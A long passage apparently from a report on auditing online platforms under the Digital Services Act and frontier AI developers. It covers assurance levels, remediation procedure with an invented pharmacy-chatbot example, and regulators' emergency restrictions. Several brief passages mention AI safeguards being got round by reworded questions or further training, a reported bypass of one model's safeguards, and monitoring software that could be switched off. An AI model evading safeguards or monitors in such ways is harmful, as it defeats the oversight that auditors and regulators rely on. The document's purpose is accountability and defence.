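Auditors also disagree about whether to fail a platform for a problem it fixed during the year. The Regulation requires them to document a temporary breach but doesn't specify which conclusion to give. EY gave Apple's App Store a negative conclusion for a problem that Apple had already corrected. According to KPMG, other auditors used a subcategory of "positive with comments" for problems that the platform had remedied during the audit period.

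A negative conclusion is most informative when the auditor has addressed the platform's reasons. In the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

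They also warn that the reports do not address whether companies keep their users safe. That is a fair description of the results, but the Regulation requires auditors to judge whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the platform handled the risks before and after introducing the measures. A positive conclusion on that duty ought to mean that the measures work. Albert found that first-round auditors had largely checked only procedure, such as whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a measure.

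### Why almost every platform fails overall

The auditor also gives one overall opinion on all the legal duties together, and a separate opinion on each voluntary code the platform has signed. KPMG, which performs such audits itself, counted the results of the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
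| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Overall opinions: negative | 84% | 83% |

Negative conclusions on single duties nearly halved, but the share of negative overall opinions barely changed, because under Article 8(6) of the Regulation one negative conclusion on any duty makes the whole opinion negative. The App Store's negative conclusion on the problem Apple had already fixed was therefore enough to make its overall opinion negative, even though 87 of its 90 conclusions were positive.

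This opinion gives readers little information. Suppose a platform has 100 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one, and assume for illustration that failing one duty doesn't affect its chance of failing another. Its chance of receiving no negative conclusions is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about one in 500. At the first round's failure rate of 11%, the chance would be about one in 115,000. Nearly every platform would fail in both cases, so the overall opinion would barely reflect the improvement from 11% to 6%.

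Real failures aren't independent. A platform with chaotic records tends to fail several duties, while a well-organised one may fail none. Three of the 23 platforms in the second round (Stripchat, Snapchat and X) had no negative conclusions on single duties, far more than one in 500. The risk also varies by duty: 43% of the second-round reports had a negative conclusion on telling people promptly what the platform had decided about their notice, while none had one on recommender systems. Still, 19 of the 23 platforms received the same opinion, so the opinion does little to distinguish between them.

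X's overall opinion was still negative. KPMG attributes this to the number of open Commission investigations, which led the auditor of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion. X's result doesn't seem to fit the rule, because a negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion. Read literally, the rule would have made X's opinion "positive with comments", since duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion don't count under it. That would have been worse, because a reader would have taken it as a pass. It would have been sounder to withhold the overall opinion and explain why.

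A count of the conclusions would be more informative than any of these labels. An auditor could write "three negative, 14 without a conclusion, 73 positive" and name the failed duties on one line, and readers could see whether the platform had failed to protect children or had left a figure out of a report.

The fall from 11% to 6% also needs careful interpretation. KPMG's three percentages for individual duties add up to 100% in each year, so they appear to leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. The second round also included four platforms that were not in the first, and X had replaced an unusually critical auditor, which by itself removed some negative conclusions from the total.

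Wikipedia's results show how much the counting method can matter. It was the only platform with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the largest share of negative conclusions, 23%, in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so a single failure could count several times. Some of the overall improvement is probably real. Negative conclusions on manipulative interface design, for instance, fell from about 26% to 5%. But the overall improvement does not show that platforms broke the law half as often.

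### No conclusion on duties under investigation

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the rules on notices of illegal content, complaints, the protection of minors and systemic risks. KPMG did the same on six provisions for TikTok. The Commission was investigating the platforms, and the auditors argued that it might have collected evidence that they were breaking the law. Reasonable assurance requires sufficient evidence, and the auditors said they couldn't reach a conclusion without seeing what the Commission had and judging how important it was.

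Holznagel replies that Article 37 of the Act, which requires the audits, contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY also could not blame a lack of access, since it wrote that Meta had "cooperated fully" with its requests.

The Delegated Regulation requires auditors to test where they have reasonable doubts. Outside warnings can create such doubts, and Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as one. On that reading, an investigation seems to oblige the auditor to test more.

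The Regulation allows for some gaps, since it requires an auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance to explain the circumstances. Zalando's auditor gave no conclusion on a number of duties because it had too little evidence, which seems to be the situation the provision is meant for. The dispute is over whether evidence that might exist in the Commission's files creates the same situation. If it did, an auditor could never reach reasonable assurance, because a whistleblower or a researcher might always hold evidence too. The auditors' best answer, which seems right but incomplete, is that a formal investigation is a much stronger sign of contrary evidence than the general possibility that someone holds it.

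But unseen evidence of a breach is a good reason to withhold only a pass, not a failure. If an auditor's own tests show that a third of complaints went unanswered, further evidence of wrongdoing held by the Commission could only confirm the result. FTI's negative conclusions on X were of this kind. An auditor who finds nothing wrong could still publish the tests and their results and withhold only the conclusion, which would at least give the Commission and the public some evidence to use.

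Albert suspects that the firms' underlying worry is liability, because an auditor who passes a platform just before the Commission fines it could face professional or legal challenge. The firms have not stated this motive, and their official justification is the missing evidence.

Later events show why a firm might worry. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced provisional findings that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, and that Meta had also failed on notices of illegal content and on appeals against moderation decisions. EY had reached no conclusion on provisions in each of these three areas for Facebook, and KPMG had reached none on researchers' access at TikTok. If they had given positive conclusions, the Commission would have contradicted them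 within a year. Reaching no conclusion protected the firms from that, but it also meant that their audits gave no warning of what the Commission now thinks were serious problems.

Platforms' compliance rates also look higher when they leave out provisions on which the auditor reached no conclusion. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports that Meta claimed full compliance with over 90% of the provisions its auditor had evaluated, with five areas needing changes. That is consistent with 49 provisions out of 54, or 91%. If the figures describe Facebook, including the 14 provisions without a conclusion lowers the share to 49 out of 68, or 72%.

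These gaps can last a long time. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, notes that many of the open investigations date from the first half of 2024, and Albert adds that appeals could take years more. As of December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. It could end the uncertainty with brief guidance, for example by requiring auditors to complete and publish their tests whatever they decide about the conclusion.

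### The exclusion of algorithms

The other large gap is that reports by EY, KPMG and Deloitte explicitly give no assurance on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms. EY explained in its report on YouTube that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry the biases of the people who programmed them. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag, because auditors who suspect that an algorithm is flawed have a reason to test it.

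The disclaimer matters more for some duties than for others. Platforms must publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, and EY inspected YouTube's code and documentation and found that they matched the published list. That conclusion can stand even if EY has no view on whether the recommender works well. But the systemic risk duties require a platform to assess how its recommender contributes to harm and then reduce that harm. An auditor who gives no assurance on how the recommender operates has little basis for calling the platform's measures to reduce harm effective.

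A milder interpretation is that such disclaimers are partly legal boilerplate. Nobody expects an auditor to guarantee every video that YouTube recommends, just as an accountant who approves a bank's books doesn't vouch for all its software. The Regulation also allows an auditor who has no doubts to decide that no direct test is necessary. Holznagel answers that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have given ample reason to doubt recommender systems, and that auditors may test even without doubts.

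The disclaimer would be less harmful if auditors specified which conclusions the exclusion affects. For example, an auditor could write that it had confirmed that the feed without profiling worked, but had not tested whether the ordinary feed steers teenagers towards videos about self-harm. According to KPMG, auditors in the second round always did at least some direct testing on the recommender duties, because no platform's controls were good enough to rely on alone. They may therefore have examined more than their disclaimers suggest, though confirming that a setting works is very different from measuring how a feed affects people.

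This problem will become harder to avoid. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act: summary and links*), so its first audit should be due around the end of 2027. If its auditor used EY's wording, the report would give no assurance on the design or operation of the model, which is most of the product.

### Four assurance levels for frontier developers

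Brundage and colleagues proposed a finer scale in January 2026 for companies that build the most capable models. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from 1 to 4, and an auditor at a higher level takes less on trust:

| Level | What the auditor checks | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually over a few weeks, with the auditor's own tests and a few interviews | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
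| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, over months; repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that customers get the tested model | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, and major decisions as the company makes them, over years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
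| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus the hardware and logs themselves, with several separate teams and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the few developers with the most advanced systems to reach AAL-2 soon. They assumed large investments would begin soon when they set the dates for the top two levels. The cost estimates are loose, but they suggest money is not the main obstacle. A company at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 0.2% of its annual revenue on a $1 million audit.

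The paper's sample conclusions differ by assurance level. At AAL-1, an auditor might write that in three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Limited assurance uses this double-negative form, and a more skilful tester might still find such evidence. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that they reproduced the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure for that model. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company did no secret training runs above an agreed size.

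AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch honest mistakes and sloppy work, but they are not designed to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 audit would not count as an audit by some other industries' standards, but they include it because it is better evidence than a company's own assessment. AAL-4 is for cases where the reader assumes that the company, or a country, will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards, which neither side would accept on the other's word.

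The level measures the auditor's confidence in the conclusions, though people could easily mistake it for a grade. An AAL-3 audit might establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertises "an AAL-2 audit" has told its customers how thorough the audit was, but not what the auditor found.

Real assessments may not fit one level, because each level combines requirements for access, time and scope. In October 2026, METR's staff had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's, which is deeper than AAL-1 requires. But AAL-2 calls for months of work and a broader look at the company, and METR published its assessment about three weeks after Anthropic announced that the work had started. The assessment covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Giving it a single level would hide either the depth of the access or the shortness of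 the work. Auditors could avoid this by giving a level for each conclusion and listing what they took on trust.

### When a conclusion expires

Every audit conclusion applies to a particular period or version. The audit that X published in late November 2025 covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. It was almost five months out of date when it appeared, and it would be the newest available for about another year. This delay hardly matters for the duty to publish a contact address, but it matters a lot for a recommender that keeps learning or a chatbot whose developer replaces the model every few weeks.

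Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. In April the developer installs a faster filter, and in May it lets the chatbot search the web. The developer may well keep the March result on its website. That result is still true of the March version, but it is now weak evidence about the product on sale.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system, and to specify which changes would require a new review. After such a change, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until an auditor had reviewed the system again. Information security and aviation already use variants of this approach. It is harder to apply to AI because developers change their systems far more often, and nobody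 has agreed how large a change must be to require a new review.

Whatever the threshold is, the auditor should compare each new version with the one it audited. Suppose a rise of two percentage points in harmful answers triggers a review, and the developer makes ten updates that each add half a point. If the auditor compares each version only with the previous one, no update triggers a review, although the total rise is five points. Comparing each version with the audited one would trigger a review at the fourth update.

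Auditors can work on a fixed schedule, respond to particular events, or monitor a system all the time:

| Timing | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, such as yearly | Slow-changing things like governance, security and staff culture | Misses changes between audits |
| Event-triggered, such as before a release or after an incident | New models, major features and accidents | Somebody has to decide which events count |
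| Continuous and automated | Model behaviour and settings that can change daily | Covers only what software can measure |

Audits under the Digital Services Act are periodic, although the recitals mention the possibility of more frequent ones. Events can trigger the platform's own risk assessments, however, and this duty illustrates the weakness in the table. A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". According to Albert, TikTok withdrew its Lite Rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this step. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search examined the same duty and recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. But they did not say whether any particular launch should have had one, which would have required them to define "critical".

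A company that decides which events trigger a review has a reason to understate big changes. An engagement agreement could instead set objective triggers, which are cruder but harder to evade. It could require a review whenever the developer retrains the model, removes a safeguard, gives the system a new tool or reports a serious incident. Some of these reviews would be unnecessary. A developer might also delay a useful safety fix to avoid a review, so urgent fixes should be released first and reviewed afterwards.

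Continuous monitoring solves the problem of timing but creates others. If software runs a test every day with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise three or four false alarms a year even if the system hasn't changed, and someone has to investigate each one. If the company runs the monitoring software, the auditor also has to check that nobody has switched it off or used it on a different version of the model. Software can detect that a chatbot has started to answer dangerous questions, but not that the safety team has lost the argument over the next release. An auditor would learn that from minutes and interviews, which is why Brundage and colleagues want all three kinds of auditing, with one lead auditor responsible for combining the results.

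## Findings and remediation: what happens after an audit finds a problem

A negative conclusion protects nobody until the company fixes the problem, and companies often don't. In the 2022 survey of AI auditors, 80% of respondents had recommended changes that the auditee never made. A fix is more likely when the finding states clearly what to change and by when, the company has to answer in public, and somebody else checks the result.

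### What a usable finding contains

Suppose an invented company, Pellworth, runs a chatbot that answers questions from customers of online pharmacies. An auditor discovers that it handles possible overdoses badly in Polish. A usable finding has seven parts:

| Part | Question it answers | Pellworth's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should happen? | Under Pellworth's safety policy, the chatbot tells "any user" who describes a possible overdose to call emergency services, at least 98% of the time |
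| Observation | What did the auditor see? | The chatbot failed to do this for 36 of 300 test messages in Polish (12%) and 3 of 300 in English (1%) |
| Cause | Why did it happen? | Staff wrote nearly all the safety training examples in English |
| Consequence | Whom could it hurt? | A Polish speaker who has taken too much medicine may delay calling for help |
| Recommendation | What should change? | Cut the failure rate in Polish to 2% or less without making answers to ordinary questions worse |
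| Deadline | By when? | A temporary safeguard within 3 days and a lasting correction within 60 |
| Owner | Who has to do it? | Pellworth's head of clinical safety |

The cause is usually the hardest part to get right. An auditor who sees only the chatbot's answers might wrongly blame poor translation, and Pellworth would then spend a month improving the chatbot's Polish grammar. It is safer to label the cause as provisional and let the engineers test it.

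The recommendation sets the result that Pellworth must reach but lets it choose the method, because an auditor who designed the correction would later have to judge its own work. The owner matters because the training team and the product team can otherwise each assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

Companies often announce that they have "addressed" a finding, which can mean several things. Pellworth acknowledges the finding if it accepts that the auditor is right. It mitigates the problem if it reduces the harm without removing the cause, for example by showing an emergency number at the top of every Polish chat. It corrects the problem if it removes the cause. Someone outside the team that made the correction then has to verify that it worked.

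### How platforms must respond under the Digital Services Act

For every duty with a conclusion of "negative" or "positive with comments", the auditor's recommendations must be specific to that duty and include a timeframe. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation also requires an auditor that recommends specific measures to achieve compliance to explain how they would affect the materiality threshold, so the platform can tell whether they would be enough to change a fail to a pass.

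The platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an implementation report, which sets out what it will do about each one. If it declines a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other measures it has taken to address the failure. X used this option to refuse FTI's recommendations on systemic risk.

The right to decline a recommendation is reasonable, since an auditor can misread a new law. But a platform can rarely do more than write a plan within a month, so the implementation report consists mostly of promises. The main check on those promises is the next yearly audit, which tests the same duties again. The next auditor must also examine whether the platform followed the audit rules the year before, so should notice if it never responded to the recommendations.

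The Regulation ties recommendations to duties on which the auditor reached a conclusion, so where the auditor reached none, the platform has no recommendations to answer. When BDO gave no conclusion on the duties for which X was under investigation, its report did not follow up on FTI's criticisms from the year before. The Commission could close this gap by requiring each auditor to list every finding still open from the previous audit and give its current status, even if another firm made the finding.

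### What Google and Meta did with their recommendations

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many recommendations platforms accept overall, although the implementation reports are public. A count should now be easier to make because Tech Policy Press has built a library of the platforms' risk, audit and implementation reports, which people can search through an AI assistant that gives page references (Scott and Jahangir).

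Individual reports offer a partial answer. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers its second audit, in which EY examined 352 obligations across five services, including YouTube and Google Search:

| Status when Google reported | Negative findings | Positive with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected during the audit | 11 | 5 |
| Recommendation carried out since the audited year ended | 7 | 1 |
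| Still open | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 21 | 26 |

Google had dealt with most of its failures but few of the comments, which is a sensible order. EY assessed the corrections Google made during the audit, but until the next audit, readers have only Google's own account of the eight it made afterward.

Nine of the 21 negative findings related to problems from the first audit, and timing probably explains much of this overlap. For a pass, EY requires, among other things, that a control work for at least 95% of the audited year, so a fault that lasts more than about 18 days can lead to a negative conclusion. Google's second audited year began on 1 June 2024, but the first audit report was not due until late August. If EY had first reported a fault in August and Google had fixed it the next day, Google could still have failed that duty for the second year.

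The same thing can happen in the third year. EY gave Google until 28 February 2026 to correct several second-year failures, but the third audited year began on 1 June 2025. Google could correct them on the day of the deadline and they would still have been in place for nine months of the new year. Simply counting repeated failures is therefore misleading. Auditors should also report the date of each correction, to distinguish a platform that acted promptly from one that did nothing.

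Google also commits to more in some acceptances than in others. EY found that one Google Shopping policy lacked a summary, which Google said it would provide. EY also found that YouTube had not published 23 of its terms and policies in two of the EU's 24 official languages. YouTube promised to "assess those policies" and then take measures "to the extent necessary and appropriate", which leaves it free to translate none of them. For another policy that was missing in 16 languages, YouTube published the translations and linked to examples, so readers can quickly check the result.

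The Commission's template also has a place for changes to a platform's benchmarks and internal controls. Google left these changes out of its report and said it would adjust the benchmarks and controls during or after the other work. The changes matter because YouTube could translate all its current policies and still fail to translate the next one if nobody is assigned to check.

After its first audit, Meta (2024) reported that it had fixed two of the five problems found. Its Ad Library had not given enough context on why Meta took down certain ads, and Facebook Dating had not let users turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta was still working on the other three, which concerned details missing from its transparency report, such as a breakdown of moderation by type of violation.

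These problems are all fairly narrow. A larger one was developing in an area where EY had reached no conclusion, Facebook's systemic risk duties. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of views in the EU. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had neither assessed this risk properly nor taken effective measures against it, and that the risk stayed "largely unchanged" over four annual risk reports. Those reports were Meta's own, so this doesn't show a company ignoring its auditor, but it does suggest that a platform can respond to every recommendation it receives and still leave a serious problem in place.

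The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach provisional findings. Meta can now inspect the file and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it can issue a decision and a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide yearly turnover. A platform that declines a recommendation may therefore not face a fine for years.

### How often frontier developers respond in public

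Frontier developers generally have no duty to answer an outside evaluator. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published in November 2026, examined how often they do so anyway. Its researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in steps:

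- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
- Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own public safety frameworks.
- Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

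A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would a real correction that the company made quietly or announced without mentioning the evaluator.

This is the study's main limitation, because companies have understandable reasons to fix things quietly. Describing the fix for one attack can suggest others to attackers. A developer may also make dozens of changes in each release without recording which report prompted which change. The 86% may therefore include findings that companies fixed without saying so. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, for example, the share without any fix would be 43%.

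Nobody outside the companies can work out the true figure, however, which is a problem in itself. A customer reading about a dangerous weakness in a model usually can't find out whether the developer has removed it. The study's conclusion is suitably modest, that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify. (Its first author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors deeper access, so he is not new to this debate.)

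The researchers also looked for effects on policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Google had to explain publicly what it would do about a missing summary of its product ratings policy, but an AI developer may have no legal duty to respond to an evaluator who discovers that its model helps with a cyberattack. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for response, remediation, verification and follow-up would make companies' responses more consistent.

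American transport law includes a simple duty to respond. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Lawmakers could require frontier developers to respond to evaluators' recommendations in the same way, without giving evaluators the power to order changes.

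A duty to reply works only if the finding becomes public, or at least reaches a regulator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses in evaluation contracts, which let a developer keep adverse findings unpublished and disclose only that a review took place. Such findings would be missing from the Belfer Center's figures. Exit clauses are avoidable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

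### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

Publicity can sometimes push companies to fix problems when no law requires them to. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, note that early outside audits of face recognition and criminal risk scores contributed to campaigns, some of which led companies to change their systems, though other audits had no such effect.

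The best-measured success is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guessed gender from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The audit named all three companies.

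Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
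| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, could read the same results but still had error rates close to those the audit had found for their competitors. This suggests that companies respond more to being named in an audit than to learning about a problem in their industry.

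The evidence isn't conclusive. The first audit didn't include Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. The named companies might have updated their software anyway, and they could have tuned it to this set of photographs. IBM's error rate had halved, but its software still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six, so a new release shouldn't count as a correction until somebody tests it.

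Conditions were also unusually good for publicity to work, because the audit produced one number per company that anyone could understand, and outsiders could repeat the test through the companies' public services. A finding that a platform's risk assessment is too thin has none of these advantages. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners, and found that auditors have many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for communicating results or pressing for changes afterwards.

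### From a draft finding to closure

Current proposals contain most of the parts of a better procedure, though they are spread over several papers. Put together, with some details added, it would have five steps:

1. **Factual correction.** The auditor sends the company a draft, and the company has perhaps ten working days to point out errors and supply evidence. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to do this without undue influence on the conclusions. Keeping a record of every requested change would help, because a regulator could then see whether the auditor had corrected a number or softened a criticism.
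2. **Dispute.** A company may accept the facts and still reject the auditor's judgment. It then gives its reasons in writing to a panel that took no part in the audit and that neither side chose alone. The deadline for temporary safeguards keeps running in the meantime, so a company gains nothing by disputing everything.
3. **Corrective plan.** The company documents what it will do and why, with dates and an owner. It separates temporary measures from the lasting correction.
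4. **Retest.** The auditor tests the corrected system on new cases and checks that the correction has not damaged related functions. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a model whenever the developer deploys an updated version.
5. **Closure.** The auditor closes the finding once the retest succeeds, and records which version passed and what would reopen it. If the company refuses to act, the finding stays open in the published record.

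Of these steps, the Digital Services Act requires the plan and some procedure for disputes, which the platform and auditor design themselves.

The panel is the least developed step and would add cost and delay, so it probably makes sense only for negative findings. But the alternatives are worse. Letting the auditor decide leaves a company with a good argument no remedy except to hire a different auditor next year, and letting the company decide allows it to bury inconvenient findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also points out that developers and evaluators may disagree over which findings belong in a public summary, which can delay publication or cause important context to be left out. A panel could settle those disagreements too, if it had a short deadline for its decisions.

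### Pellworth's finding from start to finish

Here is how the procedure might work for the pharmacy chatbot. All the details are invented:

| Day | What happens | Status of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor sends the draft, with 36 failures in 300 Polish messages | Draft |
| 3 | Pellworth puts an emergency number at the top of every Polish chat | Mitigated |
| 8 | Pellworth shows that six of the 36 messages contain translation mistakes and describe safe doses. The auditor removes them, which leaves 30 failures in 294 messages (10.2%) | Mitigated, with corrected figures |
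| 12 | Pellworth accepts the new figures but argues that its 98% target applies to all users together | Disputed |
| 26 | The panel upholds the finding | Upheld |
| 30 | Pellworth publishes a plan to retrain the model with Polish examples | Plan accepted |
| 55 | Pellworth delivers the retrained model | Awaiting retest |
| 65 | The model fails on 5 of 600 new overdose messages in Polish (0.8%). But it now tells 54 of 600 people with ordinary questions about doses to call emergency services (9%), up from 1% | Still open, with a new fault |
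| 85 | A second retrained version fails on 4 of 600 overdose messages and gives 7 of 600 false alarms. Results in other languages have not changed | Verified |
| 90 | The auditor closes the finding for this version and notes that the correction was 25 days late | Closed |

The panel rejects Pellworth's day 12 argument that its overall failure rate is within the 2% the policy allows. Only 4% of Pellworth's chats are in Polish, so the overall rate is indeed about 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10.2%, or 1.4%. But Pellworth promises this protection to "any user" in its policy, and an average over all users can hide a group that rarely gets it. A different panel might have decided otherwise, and Pellworth should rewrite the policy so that the question doesn't come up again.

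The auditor used 600 messages in the retest because a smaller number could not have shown whether the model met the target. If the model had failed on 3 of 300, the measured rate would have been 1%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 2.6%, which is above the target. With 5 failures in 600, the upper limit is about 1.8%, just within the target.

The new fault on day 65 would have been easy to miss. Pellworth had made the model more cautious, and a model that sent everybody to hospital would have passed a retest that contained only overdoses. Customers who receive constant false alarms may also learn to ignore the real ones.

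### Why retraining makes a correction hard to verify

A programmer can often fix a fault in ordinary software by changing a few lines, and a reviewer can read the change. Retraining an AI model can alter a very large number of its weights at once, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights whether the fault is gone. The auditor therefore has to rely on new tests, and the tests the model passed before retraining no longer count for much.

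Contamination is a risk too, even if the company means well. If Pellworth adds all 30 failed messages to its training data, the auditor can no longer use them in the retest. The auditor could give Pellworth half of them and keep the other half for the retest, along with some new messages.

Findings about dangerous abilities are even harder to remedy. A model that used to explain how to make a poison may refuse after retraining but still be able to do it. Somebody might recover the ability with a reworded question or a little further training. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should test models both before and after applying safety measures. Without both results, readers can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or has good safeguards.

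A retest should compare the old and new models, each with and without its safeguards. If the new model is harmless only with the safeguards on, the company has mitigated the problem, and the auditor should record it as mitigated. That may be good enough, but the result depends on nobody removing the safeguards.

Some faults begin before training. AI now writes much of the code at frontier companies, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that flaws in that work can spread into the models it helps to build. These flaws are expensive to remove because the company has to retrain the models, and some may be undetectable. If an AI agent mislabels a data set used to train three models, correcting the data set does not fix the models, so a usable finding has to list each model as a separate item to correct.

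A filter outside the model is often easier to verify than retraining, because the auditor can test it separately and compare results with the filter on and off. But attackers may find ways around it, and it can fail in languages or situations its designers overlooked. For an urgent problem, it seems sensible to add the filter first, retrain later, and keep the finding open until both the filter and the retrained model have passed a test.

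### Who can restrict a system in the meantime

Pellworth's customers kept using the chatbot for 85 days before anyone verified a correction. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and each possible decision-maker has a weakness.

The company can act fastest and knows its system best, but it loses money by switching things off. It can reduce the temptation to keep them running by committing in advance to stop when an audit finds a problem. Bodkin and colleagues propose such a commitment for research inside frontier companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If the staff failed, they would pause that work and any release that depends on it until they had corrected the problem and the auditors had verified the correction, though they could appeal. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's permission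 to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

This is stricter than anything the platforms face, and committing in advance avoids an argument in the week of a launch. However, a company can usually cancel a promise it made to itself, unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Letting auditors order restrictions themselves seems unwise. They would have to weigh the danger against the benefits to everyone who relies on the system, which is a different job from checking it against criteria. Companies would also have more reason to withhold evidence from auditors who could restrict their systems, and auditors who depend on a company's fees would rarely use the power. Requiring auditors to report urgent dangers to a regulator immediately, without waiting for the final report, would achieve much of the same effect.

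A regulator is better placed to restrict an unwilling company. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases where users risk serious harm. But a regulator can act on poor evidence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had found that Fable 5 was riskier than other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities.

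Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory checks before launch, objects that such decisions look political even if they aren't. The officials may have had good reason to act quickly, since a working attack on a powerful model can do damage within hours. But to correct a problem, a developer needs to know which requirement it failed and what result would end the restriction.

An emergency restriction should therefore contain the same parts as a finding, even if the evidence is provisional. It should be as narrow as possible and expire after a few weeks unless the regulator renews it and explains why. In Pellworth's case, a regulator could require a human pharmacist to answer Polish questions about overdoses and leave the rest of the service running. Even a well-designed restriction comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the downloaded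 copies.

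## Who holds the auditors to account

When an audited AI system causes harm, everyone involved may be telling the truth, and the people harmed may still have nobody to hold to account. Suppose a hospital's AI triage tool tells a man who is having a heart attack to rest at home, and he dies. When his family asks who is responsible, the hospital says it bought a product with a clean audit, and the developer says it hired an expert auditor to look for faults like this one. The auditor had examined version 3 of the tool, using records the developer supplied, but the hospital was running version 4. The regulator had also relied on the audit, because the law left the checking to auditors.

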